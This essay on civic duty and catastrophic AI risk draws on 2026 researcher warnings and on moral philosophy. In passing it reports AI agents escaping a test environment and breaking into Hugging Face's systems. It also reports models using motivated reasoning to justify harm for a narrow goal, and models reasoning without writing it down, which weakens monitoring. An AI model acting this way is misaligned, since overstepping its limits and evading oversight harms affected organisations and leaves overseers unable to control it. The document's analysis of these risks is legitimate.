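# What a citizen owes on catastrophic AI risk when no one knows how to solve it

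## The question, and how things stand in December 2026

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes death or ruin on a vast scale, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it. During 2026 several of the people who build the most capable systems said in public that they take this possibility seriously and do not know how to rule it out. Their statements raise the ethical question of whether a citizen who finds the warnings credible, and sees no solution, has a civic duty to press their own government to act. A civic duty is a moral duty that a person has as a member of a political community and fulfills through public acts such as voting, writing to lawmakers or campaigning. The citizen would be pressing for domestic AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies and official pressure by which one country controls the AI developed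 or used within it.

People who have never read any philosophy ask a version of this question. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune magazine, describes a message from a friend who reports on arts and culture in local news. The friend wanted her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini thought this was the question everyone should be asking, but she found no answer in the warning that had alarmed her friend. The warning included a call for other AI researchers to speak up but no instructions for an arts reporter, though some people on social media were telling one another to call their legislators.

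### The September warnings

The warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he thought, but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful as they were. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint about the safety work at both companies was that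 it is inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it is fake.

Resignations of this kind had happened before, but public agreement from colleagues still working at Anthropic was new. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, and was not clearly on track to have one. His fuller reply, in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, is more qualified than the headlines. He considers the risk from present models low and is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, stronger successors. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

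Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Earlier disclosures by AI companies had already made people receptive to the posts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported incidents of its own soon afterwards.

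Dozens of members of Congress first responded by calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, and their ideas ranged from a new committee to an outright pause. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027.

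### Why nobody can promise an aligned system

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats one simple adjustment an enormous number of times and produces a system whose overall working nobody can fully describe. Developers can check what the system does in the situations they think to test, but they have to hope that it carries the right lessons into situations they did not think of. As models grow more capable, more of their work happens in such situations.

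Laboratories currently rely on two kinds of training to produce good behaviour. In the first, developers write down a set of principles, a grader (usually another AI) scores the model's actions against them, and training reinforces the actions that score well. Pachocki says this works well in the average case but can fail in cases that training didn't cover. He gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents kept to a rule against manipulating humans while doing other things that plainly violated the spirit of what they had learned. In the second kind of training, the model picks up a well-behaved character from examples in the data it first learns from. But if developers then train it hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to twist its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists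 this motivated reasoning among the causes of the company's own incidents, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

If training cannot guarantee good behaviour, a developer might still hope to catch bad behaviour in time. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI has mainly bet on reading that reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Its competitor Anthropic reports the same problem. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team has also moved away from its old goal of understanding models completely, towards tools that can help within 6 to 18 months. The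 two firms are about to compete for the same investors and had little to gain by inventing this weakness, which is some reason to believe them.

There has been progress. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. In October Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire published evidence that most individual units inside large language models have one main job that a person can identify, and some OpenAI staff hailed it as historic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considered it a real advance in understanding how the models work but saw no sign that alignment will soon be handled. Anthropic's chief executive is more hopeful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", though this is a claim about what careful work could achieve. OpenAI's *Managing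 frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concedes that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", which is why it now trains its frontier models with no live connection to the internet.

### Three gaps

When people say that there is no known solution to AI risk, they may have any of three gaps in mind.

The technical gap is that no one has a reliable method for aligning very capable systems. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is the clearest evidence of this.

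The political gap is the lack of a clear path to the government decisions that would lower the risk. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI without stopping it. The heads of rival companies backed him, but governments did not, at least at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Coxon, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, wrote that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The gap has since narrowed a little. By November, Amodei could point to a voluntary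 White House accord with the industry and a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

The personal gap is that people see no effect from their own acts. The arts reporter is one of roughly 750,000 people in her district, and if she phones her representative, she will probably never learn whether the call changed anything.

The technical, political and personal gaps are separate. Researchers cannot align superintelligence, but it does not follow that nothing can be done, or that a citizen's phone call is pointless. A government can forbid companies to train a stronger model without any discovery about alignment, because a system that nobody builds does not have to be aligned. The ban would need a law, inspectors and, sooner or later, an understanding with other countries. It may also need some engineering, since governments would have to check that nobody was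 cheating. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Political action would still matter if the technical problem were solved, since even a perfect alignment method would do little good if a developer in a hurry skipped it. The personal gap hardly applied to Coxon, who set Congress talking within days with a single post, but the post left the technical and political gaps about as wide as before.

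The gaps also affect one another. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and nobody could say what the extra time was for. He now thinks a year or two of delay, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a political measure can be worth having because the technical problem is still open. OpenAI, in a statement reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, wrote that whether to go ahead with self-improving AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", which a company cannot make by itself.

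### Doubts about the risk

Many people reject the premise, and some suspect the warnings are marketing. Huamani notes that AI companies have at times played up the danger themselves, and that sceptics see this as a way to make their products look all-powerful. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, when Anthropic was heading for an enormous stock market listing. That is good evidence that he means what he says, but no evidence that he is right.

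Those who doubt him have a case. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Forlini is more sympathetic but complains that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples of negligence. Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgement, given in a social media post without a calculation. The closest thing to broader support is a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. So the worry predates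 the current stock offerings and extends beyond two companies. But people who are good at building a technology may not be good at predicting its effects on the world, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as lost jobs or the power that data centres consume. This is a reasonable concern wherever public attention is scarce. It applies less to September 2026, when the one AI measure that the Speaker of the House scheduled, in the week after the warnings, concerned data centres. The two sets of concerns can also overlap. The break-in at Hugging Face was a present harm, and people who fear something much worse cite it as one of their main pieces of evidence.

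Asked about extinction on 10 September, President Trump said he had no such concerns, The Indian Express reports. He said he was concerned instead that the United States would be in a bad position if it failed to "win AI" against China. A citizen could share that fear and still worry about extinction, and would then have one reason to want faster AI development and another to want it slower.

### Who faces the question

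The ethical question applies to anyone who gives the risk some weight, even while these disputes remain unsettled. The expected loss from extinction is the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that it happens. With about eight billion people alive, Hubinger's 10% gives an expected loss of 800 million lives. Someone who thinks the probability is a hundred times lower, or one in a thousand, still faces an expected loss of eight million. At one in a million the figure is 8,000, and many other causes may reasonably come first. These figures measure how much is at stake, but they don't show that a letter to a senator would reduce the risk at all, so a person could accept every one of them and still conclude that they owe very little.

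The sums also rely on more knowledge than anyone has. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on, or justify, probabilities for the outcomes of their choices, and AI risk looks like a clear case. An alignment researcher puts the risk above 10%, the president is not concerned, and there is no series of past cases to check either view against. The remedies are uncertain too. Slowing American companies might give safety researchers more time, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead.

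The AI companies face a collective action problem, one that is solved only if many contribute, though each has reason to leave it to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the game theory puzzle in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Marks gives much the same explanation of why developers keep building something they fear. Citizens face a milder version of the problem. If enough of them press a legislature, the law may change, and it would then protect everyone, including people who did nothing to help pass it.

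Philosophers have worked on similar problems for decades, mostly without AI in mind. In climate ethics, they ask what one person owes when their own emissions make no perceptible difference and governments have failed to agree. In the ethics of voting, they ask why anyone should vote when a single ballot almost never decides a national election. Most of the arguments that bear on the arts reporter's question come from these two literatures, but they need some adjusting for AI. People who drive and fly add to the warming they protest against, whereas most citizens do not help build AI. Engineers already know how to generate electricity without burning coal, but no one has a comparable solution for alignment. Officials count every vote under a fixed rule, while no rule determines how many phone calls it takes to persuade a member of Congress.

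## Why a citizen might owe anything at all

The arts reporter could accept that AI may kill a great many people and still ask why that is her business. She did not build the systems, and nobody elected her to regulate them. Philosophers who think that people in her position owe something usually appeal to justice, rescue, complicity or social connection. She would owe more under some of these arguments than others, and some of them apply poorly to AI.

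### Helping to build just institutions

Some duties come from things people have done, such as making a promise or accepting a public office. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people also have natural duties, which apply whether or not they have agreed to anything. For example, cruelty is wrong even for someone who never promised not to be cruel. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes a natural duty of justice that requires people to support and comply with the just institutions they live under. It also requires them to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least when they can do so "without too much cost" to themselves.

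A citizen can build an argument about AI from this. Everyone should help create just institutions when they can do so easily. A just society would not let a few companies expose everybody to a serious risk of death without an effective outside check, and her country has no such check. Writing to her representative takes a few minutes, so she should do that or something similar.

Rawls was writing about rights, opportunities and wealth, so the claim that an unchecked technological risk is unjust, and not merely unwise, adds to his theory. The claim is plausible because the people who might die had no say in taking the risk, and most of them will see little of the profit. But someone who regards AI safety as a matter of sensible policy rather than justice, like flood defences, could reject the argument here.

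In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, the political philosopher Laura Valentini argues that the natural duty of justice requires less of each person as more people neglect it, which is just when people need it most. She imagines John, a British shopkeeper who comes to believe that his country treats its poor unjustly. If everyone did their part, his fair share would be to give some of his income to campaigns for reform and put off refurbishing his shop. But John can foresee that most people will do nothing, and reform cannot succeed without a critical mass of support. Valentini thinks it would be wasteful and unfair to insist that he do his share anyway.

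This probably does not excuse the reporter. Valentini limits the excuse to cases where a reasonable person could be nearly certain that the effort is pointless. Doubt does not cancel the duty, and people should normally show that they are willing to do their share, since otherwise everyone may hold back because everyone else seems to be. The reporter may doubt that the effort will work but cannot be nearly certain that it is pointless, because some members of Congress did respond to the September warnings. A phone call is also much less of a burden than a delayed refurbishment.

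Valentini adds that John may have a duty of beneficence to give away more of his money than justice requires. Beneficence is the duty to help others with one's own resources, and it differs from justice in whether the recipient can demand the help. If Carl has paid Jenny's food delivery company for meals, he can demand them. If he is instead a hungry stranger whom Jenny meets abroad, she should still feed him, but he can only ask. In the same way, if pressing for AI laws is a duty of justice, the reporter's fellow citizens can demand that she do her share. If it is a duty of beneficence, she would still be wrong to do nothing, but no particular person could demand that she make a phone call.

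### Rescue

The best-known argument from beneficence is in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote in 1971 while millions of refugees from East Bengal were going hungry. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, although it will muddy his clothes, because if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He prefers a stricter version of this principle, under which we may stop helping only when we would have to give up something of comparable moral importance. The milder version is enough for the reporter, since a few minutes on the phone are not morally significant beside mass death. Singer also had politics in mind, and his opening paragraph criticises people for not writing to their members of parliament as well as for giving too little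 money.

Singer's principle is hard to apply to AI risk because it covers what a person "can prevent", and no single caller can change a country's AI policy. Any adult at the pond can see how to save the child and can do it alone, so Singer is surely right that the presence of other idle bystanders does not reduce anyone's duty there.

The political theorist Julia Maskivker has adapted the duty of rescue to cases where a rescue takes many people. *Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit* (Maskivker 2021) describes a train carriage in which a man is beating another passenger. No rider can be sure of stopping him alone, but all of them together could do it easily, so they have a duty to act together. She thinks voting is similar, because good government prevents a great deal of harm and voting carefully is an easy way to contribute to it. Some people object that one vote is negligible, but she replies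 that one person's taxes are negligible too, and few would conclude that paying them is optional. In her view, the small acts that produce a joint result get value from it.

If Maskivker is right about voting, the same reasoning should apply to writing a letter about AI. But the riders on the train can see what would stop the attack, while citizens who fear AI cannot be sure that slowing American companies would help. The duty Maskivker defends is to vote with information and a sense of justice, and it depends on people having good reason to want the result they would produce together. Applied to AI, it would require the reporter to read about the issue before she calls.

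What a citizen owes also depends on whether anyone else is acting. In *Acts, Omissions, Emissions* (2015), the philosopher Garrett Cullity imagines eight people on a beach who could save a drowning swimmer by rowing a lifeboat together. He argues that if seven row and the eighth stays behind, the eighth does wrong even though the swimmer survives. The eighth either doesn't care about the swimmer or is unfairly leaving the work to others. If nobody else rows, the eighth has no duty to row alone, because that would achieve nothing. But he shouldn't just leave the beach, because he might be able to gather a crew.

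There is already something of a collective effort on AI, including the employees who signed the July letter and the people urging one another to call their legislators. The reporter would be joining it. But Cullity is cautious about how far such arguments apply. He cannot show that this one succeeds for personal carbon emissions, because he does not know how to weigh the good a group does against the burden on each member and the remoteness of the effect. Making a phone call is less of a burden than living a carbon-neutral life. Its effect is remote, though, because a representative, a majority, a regulator and a company would all have to act before it made anyone safer.

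### What the state does in its citizens' name

Singer's argument for rescuing people applies regardless of citizenship, so a Norwegian has as much reason as an American to save lives. But complicity might explain why citizens in particular owe something for their own government's conduct.

In *In Our Name* (2012), the political theorist Eric Beerbohm argues that democratic governments act in the name of their citizens, who can therefore become accomplices when those governments do wrong. Suppose a government uses the authority it gets from its citizens to let companies risk people's lives, and so wrongs those people. A citizen who could object without much sacrifice but keeps quiet shares in the wrong, so she should object. Maskivker uses an example of Beerbohm's to show that a tiny share can still count. Many people each spill one drop of toxic waste into a river, with the joint aim of destroying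 the population that lives along it. No single drop makes a noticeable difference, but each person does wrong by taking part.

In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith rejects the conclusion that citizens are to blame. She argues that when the state acts as an agent, ordinary citizens do not belong to it in a way that makes them culpable for what it does, though the people who work in its services may be. Her view fits the AI case better than Beerbohm's does. The polluters on the river share a murderous aim. Cullity gives a similar example of a man who guards the door while a gang beats someone. The guard is accountable even if the police never come, because he has put himself at the gang's service. It is hard to see how an American who voted for the losing side, or for the winners because of the price of groceries, has done anything comparable.

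A weaker kind of complicity may survive this objection. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, treats complicity as a form of liability that need not involve blame and sometimes calls for no more than regret. She thinks that citizens share responsibility for climate change as members of states, that this responsibility falls most heavily on people in key positions, and that states will not meet their obligations unless enough of their members push them. On this view, a congressional aide who works on technology bears much more responsibility than the arts reporter, but the reporter still has a reason to push the state to act. This is compatible with Lawford-Smith's denial of blame, because someone who is not to blame for a problem may still have to help solve it.

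### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young based her theory on separating responsibility from blame. Her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) contrasts two models. Under the liability model, whoever is at fault for a harm must answer for it. This suits a burglary but not cheap clothing sewn in sweatshops, where workers suffer even though shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments all follow ordinary practices. For such cases Young proposes the social connection model, in which people whose everyday actions contribute to a process with unjust results share responsibility for changing it. That responsibility concerns what they do next, and they can meet it only by joining with others.

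The race to build stronger AI looks like a process of this kind. Investors reward speed, customers buy the newest model, and governments fear falling behind. The reporter takes part as a voter and taxpayer, and perhaps as a customer or a saver whose pension fund owns technology shares. If Young is right, the reporter shares responsibility for changing how the race works.

Since nobody can work on every injustice, Young offers four parameters for deciding how much to do and where. The first is power over the process. The reporter has less power than an AI researcher, but unlike a Kenyan, she can vote for the lawmakers who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, and her newspaper might print an article. The second is privilege, or how much a person gains from the existing arrangement. An investor who has grown rich on AI shares should do more than a translator who is losing work to AI. The third is interest,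 a person's stake in change, which leads Young to include victims among those who should act. Interest does little to distinguish people when the danger is extinction, because everyone has the same stake. The fourth is collective ability, the capacity to use groups that already exist. A reporter who belongs to a journalists' union can raise the matter at its next meeting instead of having to found a movement.

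Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected to a responsibility that looks only forward. If the reporter does nothing this year, then by next year her inaction is in the past, and Young is unwilling to assign blame for the past. She could put off the duty forever without doing anything blameworthy. The objection is a good one, and the simplest fix is to blame people for neglecting the duty but not for the process itself. AI poses another difficulty, because some people have only a very weak connection to the process. Someone who owns no shares and never uses a chatbot contributes almost nothing to the race, but may have as much reason as anyone to want it controlled. The duty to prevent great harm when one can do so with little sacrifice explains why this person owes something better than social connection does, though Young's parameters are more useful for deciding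 who should do most.

### The Sunday drive

Climate ethics has a famous argument against putting changes in one's own consumption before political action. It bears on whether a citizen who accepts some duty should stop using AI products before she lobbies Congress about them. In *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He accepts that global warming is a grave problem and that governments ought to deal with it.

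Sinnott-Armstrong first denies that a group's duty automatically becomes a duty of each member. If the government neglects an unsafe bridge, a passer-by has no duty to repair it, or even to fill in one crack, although the bridge would be safe if everyone filled in one. Anyone who condemns the Sunday drive therefore needs a further moral principle, and he tests the candidates in turn.

The obvious principle to apply is one that forbids acts that cause harm. But global warming will happen with or without the drive, and one car could never warm the planet by itself. The drive is like pouring a quart of water into a flood. Sinnott-Armstrong allows that an unnecessary contribution can sometimes cause harm. If five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in is still a cause of the death. He says this is because the sixth person intends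 the harm and is doing something unusual, neither of which is true of someone out for a drive.

Other principles would forbid or require too much. A ban on adding to anyone's risk would rule out most ordinary driving. A rule against doing what would be disastrous if everybody did it would make it wrong to choose not to have children. A rule against joining any group that causes harm would make it wrong for a traveller to talk to a friend in an airport where the noise of conversation makes other people miss their flights. People also don't have to obey laws that ought to exist but don't. For example, someone who favours a higher petrol tax doesn't have to pay the extra voluntarily.

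Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that no defensible principle makes the drive wrong, though staying at home might be better. He thinks individuals do have an obligation to get governments to do their job, for example by working for candidates who would change policy. He would rather see someone enjoy the drive while campaigning to make it illegal than give it up and think they have done enough.

Some of these steps are open to challenge. *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that the airport case is mild, because missing a flight is not a terrible harm and the talkers may not realise what they are doing together. Joining in does look wrong when the harm is severe, the contributor knows about it and stopping would require little sacrifice. That could describe someone who pays for a chatbot every month while believing its maker may kill everyone.

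A more serious problem is that the argument seems to undermine its own conclusion. A letter to a senator is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new law, so if the drive is innocent because it changes nothing, the letter looks useless for the same reason. Sinnott-Armstrong needs a relevant difference between the two acts, and one is that they have different aims. A driver who stays at home removes only her own emissions, while a successful campaign produces a law that binds every driver. Cullity makes a related point about signals. Governments can learn what people want from a lobbying movement, but not from people turning off their lights, because they don't treat electricity use as a political opinion. These points make political action more promising than cutting one's own emissions, but whether it is promising enough depends on whether one person's act can matter at all.

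Baylor Johnson had reached a similar view two years earlier, in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). When too many animals graze a shared pasture, a herder who withdraws one cow only leaves more grass for the neighbours' cows. Johnson argues that the herder's duty is instead to work for an agreement that limits everyone. Elizabeth Cripps names both responses in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). A mimicking duty is a duty to live as one would have to under a fair collective scheme, and a promotional duty is a duty to try to bring the scheme about. She gives promotional duties priority.

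On this distinction, cancelling an AI subscription is mimicking, and asking Congress to limit the training of dangerous models is promotional. The reporter could use a chatbot to check the spelling of her letter without being a hypocrite. In one respect, abstaining has even less point here than it does with cars, because every litre of petrol adds to the gas that does the damage, while a spelling question does not itself make the next model more dangerous. A customer contributes mainly through her subscription, which helps pay for the next model, but one customer's contribution is tiny.

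The two kinds of duty can overlap. If thousands of customers cancel together and explain why, the cancellations are a political message, and joining them is promotional. Cullity notes that campaigners often persuade others by modelling the behaviour they ask for, which gives some groups a reason to require it of their members. The argument also does little to excuse the people who design the most advanced models, because there are few of them, each contributes a great deal, and what they do is unusual. They are more like the people pushing the car than the Sunday driver, except that they don't want it to go over the cliff. When Coxon resigned and published his warning, he both cut his own contribution and promoted collective action.

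### Serving the public outside politics

Jason Brennan, a philosopher known for criticising the duty to vote, accepts that people should contribute to the common good but denies that they must do it through politics. In a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argues that he is not a free rider when he enjoys art without painting or eats without farming, because he does other useful work and trades with painters and farmers. He thinks people can support good government indirectly in the same way, through the division of labour, and leave politics to others. If he is right, a nurse who contributes by caring for patients does not also have a duty to write to Congress about AI.

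Maskivker answers that voting takes little effort, so the nurse can do both. Brennan and Christopher Freiman reply that people may help in other ways instead, in an article that Freiman introduces in *Must Good Samaritans Vote?* (200 Proof Liberals, 2021). Freiman describes a Samaritan duty as a duty to give easy aid, where the burden is small and does not keep recurring, like pulling a drowning child out with a single tug. Political action on AI is hard to fit into that description because there will be another bill next year and another election after that, and a citizen who must help whenever helping is easy may never be finished.

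Maring (2022) defends voting in *Why Does the Excellent Citizen Vote*, but concedes that Brennan's objection remains formidable as long as people assume that a citizen's chief responsibility is to promote the common good. In a large country, one vote almost certainly will not affect the common good, while other activities will. Maring proposes describing the responsibilities of citizenship in some other way, but leaves open why promoting the common good through private enterprise shouldn't be enough.

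For AI, the answer depends on whether other good works can do what politics does. Nursing saves lives, but it can't get AI laboratories inspected. Only governments can compel every developer in a country to accept the same limits. Brennan could reply that specialists can do the lobbying, as farmers do the farming, and to some extent they do. But a farmer can feed people who take no interest in farming, whereas a lobbyist who claims that the public is worried needs some members of the public to be worried. Brennan's argument does show that the duty is less specifically political than it first appears. A researcher who spends her career on alignment is already doing more about the risk than a phone call would, so it would be odd to say she has neglected her duty.

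Brennan also holds that people who do vote should avoid voting badly, because careless votes add up to bad government. Maskivker agrees on this point. The same standard should apply to letters and phone calls. A citizen who has read only the most frightening headline may do more good by learning about the proposals or leaving the subject to people who have already done so.

### How experts divide the responsibility

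Specialists in AI risk assign the public little responsibility for addressing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability to the risk and on responsibility for addressing it.

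Companies that develop general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all of the risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scored the same on most of them. Affected stakeholders, which include the public, mostly scored 2 to 3, or "minimally" to "moderately" responsible. Users of AI scored no higher than moderate in the results, though the study's discussion describes their responsibility as moderate to high for many risks. The order was nearly reversed for vulnerability, with users and the public both scoring 4 to 5. One participant thought that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

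This is useful evidence about who can do something about AI risk, since people who study the subject know more than most about that. Ability matters because every argument for a civic duty assumes that the citizen can contribute without unreasonable sacrifice. The evidence is much weaker on who ought to act. Participants gave a single score for responsibility, which the study defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert who gave the public a 2 may have meant that the public owes little, or only that it can do little and did not cause the problem. Even the obligation part concerned how far an actor should lead or initiate efforts, and a person can have a duty to support an effort without having to lead it. Saeri and colleagues recognise that much of the disagreement over responsibility is about values, which more data would not settle. Expertise in AI risk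 does not make the participants authorities on what citizens owe one another.

Ordinary Americans seem more willing to include themselves among those who should act. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, using scenarios in which a fictional chatbot goes wrong. Many participants called on users and the public, as well as government and industry, to address the risks. The scenarios concerned everyday failures, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question, where a user can check the output, so the survey is a poor guide to what people think they owe on extinction risk. Even a majority opinion would not create a duty.

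The Delphi scores are also compatible with a civic duty. Saeri and colleagues observe that, without enforcement and liability rules like those in other dangerous industries, the companies and officials responsible for AI face little pressure to act. In a democracy, some of that pressure has to come from voters, and the study had no separate category for the public as voters.

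## Whether there can be a duty when no one knows a solution

The arts reporter might agree that she would owe something if people could prevent an AI catastrophe, and then deny that they can. Most moral philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A paramedic who cannot reach a burning house in time does not wrong the people inside. Applied to AI, the principle gives a short argument for doing nothing:

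1. If people ought to solve a problem, they can solve it.
2. Nobody can solve the problem of catastrophic AI risk.
3. So nobody ought to solve it.
4. So no citizen has a duty to press a government about it.

The third line follows from the first two. Lawford-Smith explains in *Understanding Political Feasibility* that if "ought" implies "can", then "cannot" implies "not ought", where a person who cannot do something lacks either the ability or the opportunity. But the fourth line does not follow. A doctor who cannot cure a patient may still have to treat the pain. Similarly, the reporter can phone her representative whether or not anyone can do anything about superintelligence, so the principle alone does not rule out a duty to phone.

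The objector can reply that the point of phoning was to help bring about a safer outcome, and if no such outcome is available, the call is as useless as rowing out to a ship that has already sunk. The argument for doing nothing therefore depends on how one person's duty relates to what people can achieve together.

### The activist's three claims

Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* sets out that relation in three claims, which he calls the activist's perspective, with climate change as the main example. The first, collective capability, is that together we can make substantial progress towards resolving an issue without giving up too much. The second, collective obligation, is that we ought to do so because we can. The third, resulting individual obligations, is that the same considerations give each of us some obligation to help, at least when the chance of success is high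 enough. Other duties may outweigh this obligation.

When no one knows a solution, the claim of collective capability is harder to defend, and the other two claims depend on it. Björnsson can defend it for climate change partly because many of the tools exist. Renewable energy keeps getting more efficient, and scientists have assessed in detail what various policies would do. Someone worried about AI can't point to comparable tools.

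Björnsson's account of collective obligation still helps, because it shows what people would have to be capable of to share a duty. Only moral agents can have obligations, and a crowd with no leader and no way of making decisions does not look like an agent. Björnsson argues that people nevertheless share an obligation to do something if it is morally important that they do it and they would reliably do it if they all cared as much as morality can demand. Caring about something, in his sense, means being disposed to notice what affects it and to spend resources on it.

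He imagines some teenagers who have chased a cat up a tree and left it stuck there. If they all cared properly about the cat, they would organise and get it down, so they share an obligation to do so, even though they are only a group of friends. Suppose it takes two people to put up the ladder. A teenager who is alone cannot rescue the cat, so she has no obligation to. If the others are there but refuse to help, she still cannot rescue it and still has no individual obligation to, but she may share an obligation with them that they are together failing to meet.

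On Björnsson's account, nobody would have an obligation to rescue a cat from a tree taller than any ladder, because no amount of caring would get it down. Similarly, even if everyone alive cared as much as they should about surviving, researchers might still not find a reliable way to align very capable systems. But people who cared that much would surely not build a system they expected to kill them. So on this account, humanity could share an obligation not to build dangerous systems without having any obligation to align them.

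This depends on what people believe, because Björnsson's kind of obligation takes account of the information they have and of confusions that are not their fault. A developer who has studied the warnings and honestly thinks them mistaken could care properly about human life and still keep building. Caring properly would more reliably lead developers to study the warnings than to stop building. So there is firmer support for a shared obligation to find out how serious the risk is than for a shared obligation to stop.

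### Degrees of "can"

Not knowing how to solve a problem does not show that it is impossible to solve. In 1900 nobody knew how to build a working aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine. Somebody built an aeroplane within a few years, but a perpetual motion machine is impossible. The claim that nobody can solve AI risk usually rests on the observation that nobody knows how, which is not enough to show that "ought implies can" cancels a duty.

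A person can have a duty to try something even when they are very unlikely to succeed. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first try. It would be odd to say that you are able to draw that card, since you have only a 1 in 52 chance, but you obviously ought to pick a card.

Gilabert explains such cases by distinguishing hard constraints from soft ones. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints, and a demand that violates them is void. Economic systems, political institutions and cultures are soft constraints, which make an outcome less likely without ruling it out. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. In separate papers, each argues that feasibility has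 an all-or-nothing sense and a sense that comes in degrees, and that politics mostly needs the second.

Lawford-Smith defines the degree of feasibility as a conditional probability:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here O is the outcome and max A is the best action open to the agent for producing it. She uses the best action because we learn little from a poor attempt. To find out whether someone can break a window, we ask what happens if they throw a brick at it, not if they stare at it.

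The definition assumes that the agent tries to bring about the outcome, so the agent's own reluctance doesn't make it less feasible. Otherwise people could escape their duties by not wanting to fulfil them. Other people's reluctance does count, as a soft constraint, so the same outcome can be easy for one agent and hard for another. For example, Kim Jong-un could readily let North Koreans leave, while Australia can do much less to help them leave.

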